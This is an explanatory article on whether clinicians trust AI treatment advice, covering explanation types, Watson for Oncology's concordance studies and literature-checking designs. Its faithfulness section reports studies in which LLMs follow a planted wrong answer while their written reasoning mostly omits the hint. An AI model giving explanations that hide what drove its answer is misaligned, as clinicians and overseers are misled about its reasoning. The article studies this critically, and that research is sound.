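# Clinician trust in AI treatment recommendations and the role of explanations from research evidence and genetic markers

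## What the systems recommend, how they explain it, and how trust is measured

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a suggestion or prediction about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Some systems estimate a risk, such as the chance that a patient with pneumonia will die. Others propose a diagnosis, drug or operation. Many newer systems use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in ordinary prose. Since 2023, researchers have tested LLMs on real cancer cases.

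Many systems also show a reason for the suggestion, such as a published trial, a guideline passage, a mutation in the tumour, or the laboratory values that most influenced it. Developers add these reasons hoping that doctors will accept more good advice and reject more bad advice. Telling the two apart is hardest when the advice departs from the guideline or from what most clinicians would do for that patient, because doctors then cannot check it against their usual practice.

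### From a patient's record to a decision

Much of the recent work concerns tumour boards, meetings where specialists agree on a treatment for a cancer patient. Surgeons, medical oncologists, radiation oncologists, pathologists and radiologists usually attend. A molecular tumour board does the same but starts from genetic findings. According to *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026), rising caseloads and the growing volume of molecular data are putting pressure on these meetings, which explains the interest in software that could prepare or check their decisions.

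Suppose a man has a tumour of the larynx. A doctor condenses his record into a page covering the tumour's stage, the biopsy result, the radiologist's report and his other illnesses. The LLM receives that page but usually not the scans. It recommends a treatment, such as surgery followed by radiotherapy, with a paragraph of reasons. The board reads both and adopts, amends or ignores the recommendation.

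Errors can enter at any of these points, and errors at the earliest one are easy to miss. Konzmann and colleagues describe one study in which the model and the board often disagreed because the summary had left out the patient's frailty or the limits of local resources. The reasons shown on the screen may well look complete even then, because they cover everything the model received.

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested advice from two LLMs, run on local computers, in a working tumor board for 17 patients. The board made its own decision as usual before seeing the models' advice, so the advice could not influence the initial discussion. In one case the board changed its plan because a model had suggested a follow-up examination that nobody had yet done. In the other 16, neither model substantially improved the plan.

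### Four kinds of explanation

A feature explanation lists the patient data that most influenced the model's output. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses an Alzheimer's study in which a research team trained three neural networks to sort brain scans into four grades of dementia, each with more than 82% accuracy. To show which parts of the brain had mattered, the team used LIME, which builds a simple model that approximates the complicated one for inputs close to a single case, then uses the simple model to identify the important inputs. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network, whereas a neurologist would expect roughly the same regions every time. Either the networks relied on different cues or the simple models misrepresented them, and a clinician can't tell which from the highlighted regions.

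That uncertainty is inherent in the technique. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if a stand-in matched the original model in every respect, the original would itself be readable and no stand-in would be needed. Any stand-in a developer uses is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

An evidence-based explanation points to research papers, trial results or guideline passages. Its appeal is that a doctor can open the source herself and check whether it covers her patient. One system in the review by Konzmann and colleagues, TheSerenityBot, supplied an older LLM with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres. Its accuracy was 89%, compared with 86% for the same LLM without the guidelines. Many such tools run a search first and give the results to the model, a method known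 as retrieval-augmented generation.

A marker-based explanation cites a genetic finding in the patient or the tumour. For example, a system might recommend osimertinib for a patient with lung cancer and cite a mutation in the EGFR gene, since the drug blocks the altered protein that the gene produces. The weight such a link deserves depends on the evidence for it, which expert groups grade on formal scales.

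Finally, an LLM can write out its own reasoning, usually as a series of steps before the answer, called a chain of thought. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial LLMs questions from a medical exam and asked for up to five steps, each with a phrase copied from the question. One question describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and a good set of steps would cite those signs.

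Written reasoning of this sort is the easiest explanation to produce and to read, and researchers often rely on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and judged that 14 of the 35 medical papers made central claims that depend on the written steps showing how the model actually reached its answer. An LLM classified the papers from excerpts, so the count is approximate.

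### True, faithful and medically sound

An explanation is faithful if it reports what led the system to its recommendation. A true explanation can still be unfaithful. Suppose a senior colleague writes in a referral letter that he would favour a certain drug, and the LLM recommends the drug because of that remark. Its explanation leaves out the remark and cites a real trial, which it summarises accurately. A doctor who checked the trial would not discover the omission.

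Afolabi and colleagues tested something similar. They took 100 exam questions and added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. Three LLMs from 2025 then chose that option in 74 to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the worked examples always placed the right answer at position B, the models did not become more likely to choose B. Models trained to follow instructions may comply more readily with an outright statement of the answer than with a stray remark in a letter. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that tests with hints can overstate unfaithfulness, though they regard any notable amount of it as dangerous.

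In a second test, the same group hid, one at a time, the phrases that a model had cited as its reasons, and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, but the model may still have used reasons whose removal made no difference. In the case of the baby boy, silver hair and the vacuoles may each be enough for the diagnosis, so hiding one changes nothing even if the model used both. Afolabi and colleagues accept that hiding single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence. They also found that hiding a reason corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. However, the effect was clearest in ChatGPT, which had answered only 8 of the 100 questions wrongly, so its correction rate is based on very few questions.

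In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a test on 150 exam questions, correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. Overlapping clues may also explain part of this result. Whatever the cause, a high exam score is not evidence that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answers. Examining the model's internal computations would be a more direct check, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of the available tests, found no clinical study that had done so.

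Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful account of a model's reasoning: changing a stated step should be able to change the answer, the answer should depend only on the stated steps, and the steps should omit no critical cause. They add a looser condition, that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that a faithful account of a model that reasons badly will contain bad reasoning.

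Some systems meet these conditions by design. Hildt describes a British tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults that combines a model learned from data with if-then rules drawn from national guidance and a clinician's expertise. It gives a yes or no only when the model and the rules agree, and otherwise sends the patient to a senior psychiatrist. Because the rules help produce the result, showing them to the doctor accurately explains at least the rule-based part of the process.

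For a single decision, a doctor should perhaps care less than the literature implies about whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its recommendation. If the cited trial is real and fits the patient, it supports the treatment regardless of how the model worked. Faithfulness matters more for later patients, because a clinician who knows what drives the model's output can foresee where it will go wrong.

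A faithful explanation can also be a bad medical reason, and the standard example is pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers were training models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could decide who could safely stay at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals admitted these patients at once and treated them intensively, and the treatment lowered their death rate. A model that used the rule to send them home would have put them at grave risk, even though its explanation was faithful.

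Experts disagree on how to fix such a pattern. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes that a doctor who sees it can correct it by hand, for instance by setting the weight of asthma to zero. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, think this doesn't fix the underlying problem. The model predicted how likely a patient is to survive with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know what would happen without that care. After the asthma weight is corrected, the predictions for all other patients still assume usual care.

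Lasko and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the effects of treatment also show up beyond asthma. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* looked at pneumonia records from 1989 and found that the risk of death jumped at certain levels of urea in the blood. Without treatment, the risk would probably rise smoothly with urea, so the jumps suggest that doctors changed treatment at particular cut-offs and that the model learned the effects of those changes as well as those of the disease.

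Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, distinguish explaining a prediction from justifying a treatment. A list of the most important features may be enough to tell a patient her risk, but justifying an intervention requires a mechanism or an account of what would happen under the alternative. They also present the opposing view of the philosopher Alex London, who would put accuracy first because medicine often works well on tested associations that nobody can explain. London's argument is strong when the treatment itself has been tested, but the asthma model was accurate on the question it had learned to answer, which was not a test of treatment.

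### Why personalised advice is often unusual

Guidelines rest largely on clinical trials, whose main results are averages over the people who took part. Most patients never take part in a trial. Konzmann and colleagues put enrolment in cancer trials at 3 to 5%, although many more patients are eligible. Investigators also commonly exclude people with other serious illnesses, so applying a guideline to a frail patient with two diseases is already an extrapolation.

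A trial's average result can be misleading even for patients who took part. In an invented trial, drug A helps 60% of patients and drug B helps 50%, so the guideline recommends A. But those averages could combine two groups. Among 80 of every 100 patients, A helps 65% and B helps 45%. Among the other 20, who share a marker, A helps 40% and B helps 70%. A system that recognised those 20 would correctly recommend B for them, against the guideline.

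Now suppose the marker has nothing to do with the drugs, and the pattern arose by chance because someone searched through hundreds of markers. The system will still recommend B and show the same marker, and the recommendation will look just as precise. Before treatment, a clinician may be unable to tell it from a recommendation based on a real effect. Afterwards, the clinician can learn little from one patient's outcome, because B fails in 30% of the patients for whom it is the better choice.

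Unusual advice can also be systematically wrong. In one study reviewed by Konzmann and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 agreed with experts on clear-cut brain tumours but leaned towards treatment in uncertain cases, where the experts were more inclined to hold back. A doctor who saw only one of those suggestions could easily have mistaken the bias for a judgement about that patient.

### Trust, reliance and a worked example

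Trust is a clinician's stated belief that the system's advice is good, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is whether the clinician's decision follows that advice. Definitions vary. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty. The distinction between attitude and action matters most for interpreting the evidence, because a doctor can praise a system but ignore its advice, or follow the advice of a system they distrust because they are tired after a long shift.

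Over-reliance means following wrong advice. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount the evidence against it. Strong and colleagues found studies in which automation bias appeared under time pressure or when clinicians found an explanation highly reassuring.

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Hildt describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which a system analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest. The system recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who did not, and they seem to have tended to neglect the alerts. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have contributed. The system's many false alarms may also have made dispatchers wary, but no researcher has asked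 them why they responded as they did.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is easy to miss with other measures, as an invented example shows. A system advises on 100 cases and is right in 80. Without an explanation, doctors accept 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanation A, they accept 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. With explanation B, they accept 90% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice.

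| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Appropriate decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 10 | 66 | 66 |
| Explanation A | 72 | 16 | 88 | 76 |
| Explanation B | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

Doctors accept correct advice equally often with A and B, but only B helps them tell correct advice from wrong advice. A hospital that tracked only how often its doctors accepted the advice would prefer A, because they accept it 88 times with A and 76 times with B. Counting appropriate decisions also makes A look better than it is. Doctors make 76 appropriate decisions with A and 66 with no explanation, but the number of patients treated on wrong advice rises from 10 to 16. A's gain comes from doctors agreeing more often with a system that is usually right. If they followed it blindly, they would make 80 appropriate decisions, more than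 they make with A.

The gain from A also disappears when the system is less accurate. A adds 20 percentage points to the acceptance of right advice and 30 to the acceptance of wrong advice, so it increases the number of appropriate decisions only if the system is right in more than 60% of cases. If the system is right in half, doctors make 60 appropriate decisions out of 100 without an explanation, 55 with A and 85 with B. A system with 80% accuracy overall may not be right as often when its suggestions depart from usual practice. These totals also give equal weight to rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice, although the two errors are seldom equally harmful in medicine.

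### What the usual studies can show

Trust ratings are common and easy to collect. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found 57 that measured trust explicitly. Of these, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and 6 checked whether trust matched the quality of the advice (some used several methods). A rating can indicate whether doctors are likely to try a system, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that doctors like equally. Ratings may also reflect how polished an answer sounds. When Afolabi and colleagues showed ten laypeople and five physicians LLM answers to patients' questions, the laypeople rated all three models similarly well, while the physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm.

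A vignette study is an experiment in which clinicians make decisions about written or simulated patients. Since the researchers know the right answer, they can deliberately include wrong advice and fill in every cell of the table above. This is the most direct way to measure over-reliance, but it is less realistic because nobody's health depends on the answer and the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong.

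Most studies of AI advice for tumour boards measure concordance, the share of cases in which the system and the clinicians choose the same treatment. Of the 31 studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 compared LLM advice with a board's decisions. Concordance tends to be lower in harder cases, reaching about 94% in breast cancer with the better models but 20 to 60% in complex sarcomas, which are rare tumours of bone and soft tissue. This may mean that the systems are competent in routine cases and weak in hard ones, but experts are also likely to disagree with each other most over the hard cases.

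*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, reports roughly 60 to 70% agreement between the models and the board, but notes that a board's decision is not necessarily the single correct answer. Chemotherapy made up 77 of the board's 107 decisions, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with the board on the type of treatment in 72% of cases.

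Other studies have the same limit. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one LLM agreed substantially with the board while another was more cautious and agreed less, but agreement alone cannot show whether the caution was a mistake. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* states that it measured neither the accuracy of treatment nor patient outcomes. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* used a more careful design. It ran each of 30 cases three times on different days, because the advice could vary between runs, and compared the majority answer with the guidelines and with the board separately. The separate comparisons at least show where the board had departed from the guidelines.

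Concordance is close to useless for judging unconventional advice. An unusual suggestion counts as a failure whether or not it is right, and repeating a board's mistake counts as a success. In the head and neck study, the models' one useful contribution was to point out a forgotten examination, which would not be counted in a tally of matching treatments.

Trials that measure patient outcomes are the most relevant, but they are scarce. Strong and colleagues found 26 studies of treatment decisions, of which 4 judged the system by patient outcomes. One of the 4 was a randomised trial of decision support for asthma that counted flare-ups. Such a trial can show that patients did better with the system than without it. To show that the explanation helped, researchers would have to give every group the same advice and vary only the reasons shown with it.

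## Watson for Oncology and the literature attached to its advice

Watson for Oncology was an early large-scale attempt to give cancer teams ranked treatments for a particular patient, alongside published research. IBM's Watson software became famous in 2011 when it won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The next year, IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York that the hospital's specialists would train a version for oncology. Hospitals began using it commercially around 2015, many of them in Asia, and by mid-2018 IBM said 230 hospitals were using it.

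A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson", and the software sorted treatments into three groups. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) describes these groups. Green marked "recommended" treatments, which had clear evidence behind them. Yellow, or orange in some accounts, marked treatments "for consideration", which were alternatives that might suit the patient. Red marked treatments that were "not recommended" because of a contraindication or clear evidence against them. The options came with links to guideline passages and journal articles, which IBM advertised as "the rationale and supporting evidence for each approach".

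### How specialists trained the ranking

The colour labels came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, published in Scientific American, describes a 2017 session in which reporters from the medical news site STAT watched three of them prepare the system for bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist wondered whether any treatment deserved a green label without evidence, since many of these decisions had no randomised trial behind them. They continued through the scenarios anyway. The system learned which treatments these doctors preferred, and its training did not take into account whether the hospital's patients had lived or died.

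Many of the training cases were "synthetic", meaning that the hospital's doctors invented them to represent typical groups of patients. IBM had started with real records before switching to these. Internal IBM slides from July 2017 list 635 cases for lung cancer, the most among eight cancers, and 106 for ovarian cancer, the fewest. One or two doctors had trained the system for each cancer. STAT made the slides public in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

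Memorial Sloan Kettering defended training Watson on invented cases by saying that old records do not reflect the newest standards of care. That is a fair point, because a system trained on old records would keep recommending old treatments. But invented patients have no outcomes, so a system can learn from them only which treatments its trainers would choose.

### Papers found after the treatment

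When a doctor asked for advice, the software also searched the literature, some of which Memorial Sloan Kettering had selected, for studies that supported its recommendation. STAT's reporters concluded that the recommendation came from the software's training, not from those studies. This broadly fits a technical description in Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, which IBM employees helped to write. The paper identifies the training cases as the system's "ground truth", meaning the answers it learned to reproduce, and describes a separate library of articles that the software searched for matches to the patient and the therapy.

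The literature influenced the ranking indirectly, because the trainers had read it and tried to follow it where good evidence existed. But the papers shown on the screen had not produced the ranking. In the previous section's terms, they were an evidence-based explanation but not a faithful one, even if each paper was accurate.

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there. Watson supported the recommendation with a study in which the drug had worked in patients whose cancer *had* spread to the lymph nodes, so the study did not justify giving it to his patients. Kang could not find out the actual reason for the recommendation because Watson had no way of showing how it had arrived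 at the drug. A New York oncologist may have had a good reason for choosing it, or Watson's trainers may have made a mistake.

The paper still helped Kang, because it let him see the mismatch. A generalist who read only the title and the survival figures could easily have missed it. Even a paper that fits the patient can show that the treatment works but not why the software ranked it above the others. A search might also have found papers supporting the second choice. The doctor gets the opinion of a few specialists at one hospital, plus the results of a literature search.

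Some users thought they were getting much more. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a thoracic specialist told patients that Watson amounted to "a worldwide consultation". An oncologist there said the articles made him more confident in a chemotherapy his team had already chosen, although Watson had told him nothing new. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, where five doctors and the patient sat in front of Watson's display, the head of the programme said the survival rates on the screen made it embarrassing for senior doctors to insist on a different treatment. Showing these rates may be a healthy check on seniority, but it also makes the preferences of the New York trainers look like published data.

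### How often doctors agreed with it

Most of the research on Watson measured its concordance with clinicians, which cannot show whether either side was right. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) ran 638 breast cancer cases through Watson in 2016. The tumour board at Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore, India, had considered these cases between 2014 and 2016. Treatments had changed in the meantime, so the board did a blinded second review of the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson. After that review, the board's choice was among Watson's green or yellow options in 93% of cases. Agreement was lower for the earliest and the most advanced cancers, and for most groups of patients over 45.

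The board's second review had a sensible purpose, but it could only raise the agreement rate because the board did not revisit cases where it already agreed with Watson. *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* (Healthcare IT News) reported early agreement rates of 90% and, in a separate retrospective analysis, 73%. The 73% figure may be the rate before the board reconsidered.

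Counting yellow options as agreement also raised the agreement rate considerably. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) breaks the 93% down into 62% green and 31% yellow. Zhou and colleagues pooled seven studies with 1,738 patients and found the clinicians' treatment among Watson's green options in 55% of cases and among its yellow options in 29%, which makes 84% agreement if both count. Watson had marked the treatment red in another 10% of cases and had not offered it in the remaining 6%.

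Results also varied by country and by cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* brings together these figures from Asian hospitals:

| Country | Breast | Lung | Colon and rectum |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% colon, 93% rectum |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% | 89% |
| China | 79% | 97% | 89% (stage II colon only) |

Some of the disagreement had little to do with medical judgement, and these studies largely measured how closely local practice resembled practice in New York. In South Korea, researchers reported that national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. Economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement in the Chinese figures above. Oncologists also followed different guidelines. Those at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok used Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer,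 whereas those in Taiwan used American ones and expected Watson's advice to suit them, apart from the doses. In Denmark, where an unpublished test found agreement in only about 33% of cases, a hospital director complained that Watson gave too much weight to American studies, and the hospital dropped the project.

Differences within a single cancer are harder to interpret. Oehring and colleagues list agreement rates for colorectal cancer from 48.9% to 91%. Part of that range may again come from how agreement was counted, because the lowest figure is from a Korean study whose data, according to Zhou and colleagues, distinguished only the green options from everything else. Agreement also varied with the stage of disease. In a breast cancer study by Zhao and colleagues, included in the review, it was 77% for treatment given after surgery and 27.5% for cancer that had spread. Patients whose cancer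 has spread have often had several treatments already, and doctors differ more about what to try next.

### Who was right when they disagreed

Suwanvecho and colleagues came closer to judging the advice itself. They compiled 313 pairs of treatments for patients at Bumrungrad, each containing the clinician's choice and a green option from Watson. The two matched in 166 pairs. For the other 147, a panel of the hospital's oncologists rated both treatments without knowing which came from Watson.

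The panel favoured Watson's option in 37 of these pairs and the clinician's in 61, either because it preferred one of two acceptable treatments or because it accepted only one. In the remaining 49, it found both equally good or rejected both. So when the two options differed, the panel judged Watson's better about a quarter of the time and worse about four times in ten. For one patient with advanced lung cancer, the panel thought Watson's targeted drug, osimertinib, more effective than the clinician's choice. For a 75-year-old with earlier-stage lung cancer, it considered Watson's chemotherapy too toxic at that age.

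These proportions are rough. "Acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's own practice, which gave the local clinicians an advantage, but the researchers excluded treatments unavailable in Thailand, which helped Watson. IBM paid for the study. The study is still more informative than any concordance rate, because it shows that disagreement with the software did not reliably indicate a bad suggestion or a bad clinician.

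### When a tumour board changed its decision

In a later study at Manipal, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues followed the board through 1,000 cases of breast, lung, colon and rectal cancer between 2016 and 2018. The board made its decision, then saw Watson's recommendations and the papers offered as evidence for them, and reconsidered. It changed 136 decisions (13.6%), according to *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, an abstract for a 2019 cancer conference.

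When the researchers asked the board for its reasons, it attributed 55% of the changes to recent evidence for a newer treatment, 30% to a better personalised alternative, and 15% to insights from "genotypic and phenotypic data and evolving clinical experiences". That comes to roughly 75, 41 and 20 decisions. The last group combines genes with the patient's other characteristics and with clinical experience, so it does not show how many treatments changed because of a genetic finding.

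The abstract's figures do not fit together well. It gives overall agreement as 92%, but the rates for the four cancers, weighted by number of cases, average about 90%. The larger discrepancy is that agreement of 90 to 92% means between 80 and 100 disagreements, yet the board changed 136 decisions. The researchers do not explain this. Perhaps the board often moved from a yellow option to a green one, both of which counted as agreement, or perhaps the researchers measured agreement after the changes.

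IBM promoted the result, saying that in 55% of the changed cases Watson had supplied more up-to-date information than the doctors had, according to Fierce Healthcare's *IBM Watson Health touts recent studies*. This is possible even though Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, had admitted in 2017 that keeping Watson current was "a struggle", because a busy board can be even further behind. But no independent panel judged whether the new decisions were better than the old ones, and no comparison group reconsidered its cases without Watson. Some decisions would probably have changed on review anyway. The board also saw the recommendation and the papers together, so its stated reasons are the only evidence that the papers made the difference.

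Other doctors responded differently in two breast cancer studies cited by Oehring and colleagues. In Xu and colleagues' study of 1,977 patients, Watson's options led oncologists to change only 5% of decisions. In McNamara and colleagues' study, novice oncologists chose a treatment that matched Watson's advice in 75.5% of cases without the system and 95.3% with it. The rate for experts was 87.9%. The novices' rate may have risen because they learned from good advice or because they simply deferred to it.

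At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad. Chen's company was the majority owner of UB Songdo. Chen considered the system extremely beneficial there, and a New York specialist's preference may well be better than a generalist's guess. But these doctors were also the least able to notice when a paper did not fit the patient.

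### The internal documents

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented to colleagues a year earlier. According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal haemorrhage, and its label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Norden's presentation also criticised Memorial Sloan Kettering's recommendations for departing from national guidelines, in some cases through an "unconventional interpretation of evidence".

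The slides also described the concordance studies as designed in a way that made negative findings unlikely. STAT does not identify the studies, but Norden was a co-author of the Manipal breast cancer paper. He warned that, now that the product was on sale, a rigorous study could embarrass the company and seriously damage its business.

IBM told STAT that it had kept improving the product in response to customers and new evidence, and that 11 software releases in the previous year had added national guidelines for several cancers. Morris (2018) reported in *Fortune* that IBM also said the account was neither accurate nor timely. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the bevacizumab recommendation came up in system testing and did not involve a real patient.

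STAT found no mention in the slides of harm to any patient. Morris wrote that no patients were harmed, but that does not follow from the absence of documented harm. STAT reported in 2017 that IBM had run no clinical trial of the product, and a study that compares recommendations on paper cannot detect injuries, so hardly anyone had been in a position to find out whether patients were harmed.

In 2022 IBM sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health, the division behind the product, to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

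## Research papers and guideline passages as the explanation

Watson searched for papers only after it had ranked the treatments, and only for papers that supported them. Two later designs use published evidence to test a recommendation. A team at Cornell University built a prototype that shows doctors research for and against a suggestion. A team in Munich splits an LLM's answer into individual claims and compares each one with a guideline.

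### Advice in the manner of a colleague

Qian Yang, an information scientist at Cornell, began by studying how doctors treat each other's suggestions. Her team interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians, who search the literature for hospital staff, according to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague*. *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (Yang, Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that clinicians often consulted published research to test a colleague's suggestion. The team then designed software that would let clinicians test a machine's suggestion in the same way.

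One part of the prototype suggests a diagnosis or treatment. GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, then finds and summarises research about that suggestion. *When do doctors trust the AI's recommendation* describes a screen that shows the patient's details, medical history and laboratory results, with the evidence beside the suggestion. The evidence should help the doctor judge how robust the suggestion is and whether it applies to this patient, and it can count against the suggestion on either point. For example, if the system suggests a blood thinner for an 85-year-old after a stroke, GPT-3 might find a large trial in which the drug prevented further strokes, and another in which people over 80 bled more often.

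Yang defended this approach in an interview, Healio's *Q&A* (2023). She argued that every AI system makes mistakes in some cases, and that doctors can't tell from a general lesson in how the algorithm works whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Even an AI expert with plenty of time would find that hard to judge, whereas doctors routinely read and criticise clinical trials.

Her argument is convincing for errors about the treatment but weaker for errors about the patient. If the software misreads a kidney test and suggests a drug on that basis, the trials of the drug won't reveal the mistake. The doctor would have to catch it from the laboratory results on the same screen.

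As with Watson, the suggestion did not come from the papers. This is an advantage for Yang's purpose, because a separate search can find a study that contradicts the model. Such a search can also help hospitals that have too few patient records to train a predictive model, a use that Yang and colleagues propose for further research.

The team tried prototypes with clinicians in neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. They said the evidence was intuitive and easy to understand, and they preferred it to an explanation of the AI's inner workings. Emergency doctors were more doubtful because they seldom have time to read papers during a shift. They wanted one short summary of the whole literature. Yang called this tricky because the summary must not miss critical nuances.

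Yang told Healio she thought doctors could weigh recommendations better with the system, and she gave good reasons. But the fact that clinicians liked the display does not show that contrary studies would lead them to reject a wrong suggestion.

Clinicians' use of the prototype also raised the risk of de-skilling. A doctor who always receives a digest gets less practice at finding and criticising studies, and the design depends on her being able to do both. Doctors told Yang's team that the tool would be especially useful in hospitals with few resources, which lack the librarians that some large research hospitals employ. The risk of de-skilling may therefore be greatest in those hospitals.

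### From a question to a checked answer

GPT-3 wrote summaries in Yang's prototype, and an LLM can get a summary wrong. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) address that problem in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*. Their system starts with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds passages and an LLM writes its answer from them.

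To prepare the search, the team converted guidelines for prostate and breast cancer into plain text and cut them into overlapping passages of 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 words. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A second model turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and compares it with every passage by cosine similarity:

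similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the vector for the question and b is the vector for a passage. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software sends the seven passages with the highest values to the LLM, GPT-4o.

High similarity means that a passage is about the same subject as the question, not that it supports a particular answer. A sentence recommending a drug and a sentence warning against it can have very similar vectors. The LLM can still misread the passages or add statements that none of them contains.

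Atomic fact-checking looks for such statements. Vladika and colleagues define an atomic fact as the smallest piece of an answer that someone could verify by itself. Their example is that trastuzumab treats HER2-positive breast cancer, in which the cancer cells carry large amounts of the HER2 protein, which the drug blocks.

The process has five steps, illustrated here with an invented case. A woman has had surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, and her doctor asks what drug treatment should follow.

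1. The LLM retrieves seven passages and writes an answer. It includes the sentence "She should now receive trastuzumab for six months, with a heart scan before the first dose."
2. The LLM splits the answer into atomic facts. This sentence yields three.
3. For each fact, the software searches the guidelines again and retrieves seven new passages. The LLM compares the fact with them and labels it true or false.
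4. The LLM rewrites any false fact from the passages and checks it again, up to three times in all.
5. The LLM rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

| Claim in the first answer | What the guideline recommends | Label | Claim in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trastuzumab is a treatment for HER2-positive breast cancer after surgery | The same | True | Unchanged |
| The course lasts six months | One year | False | The course lasts one year |
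| She needs a heart scan before the first dose | The same | True | Unchanged |

The doctor sees a sentence recommending a year of trastuzumab, with each claim linked to a guideline passage. This is more useful than a list of references at the end of a page, because she can go straight to the passage behind any claim she doubts.

The same process can also remove good advice that is unusual. Trastuzumab, for example, can weaken the heart. Suppose the model had recommended six months because this woman already had heart disease and a shorter course seemed safer. The checker would label the claim false and restore the full year unless the search happened to retrieve a passage on that exception. A checker that compares everything with guidelines pushes answers towards usual practice, even when the departure is justified. Flagging the disagreement and leaving the original claim visible would be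 safer for unconventional advice.

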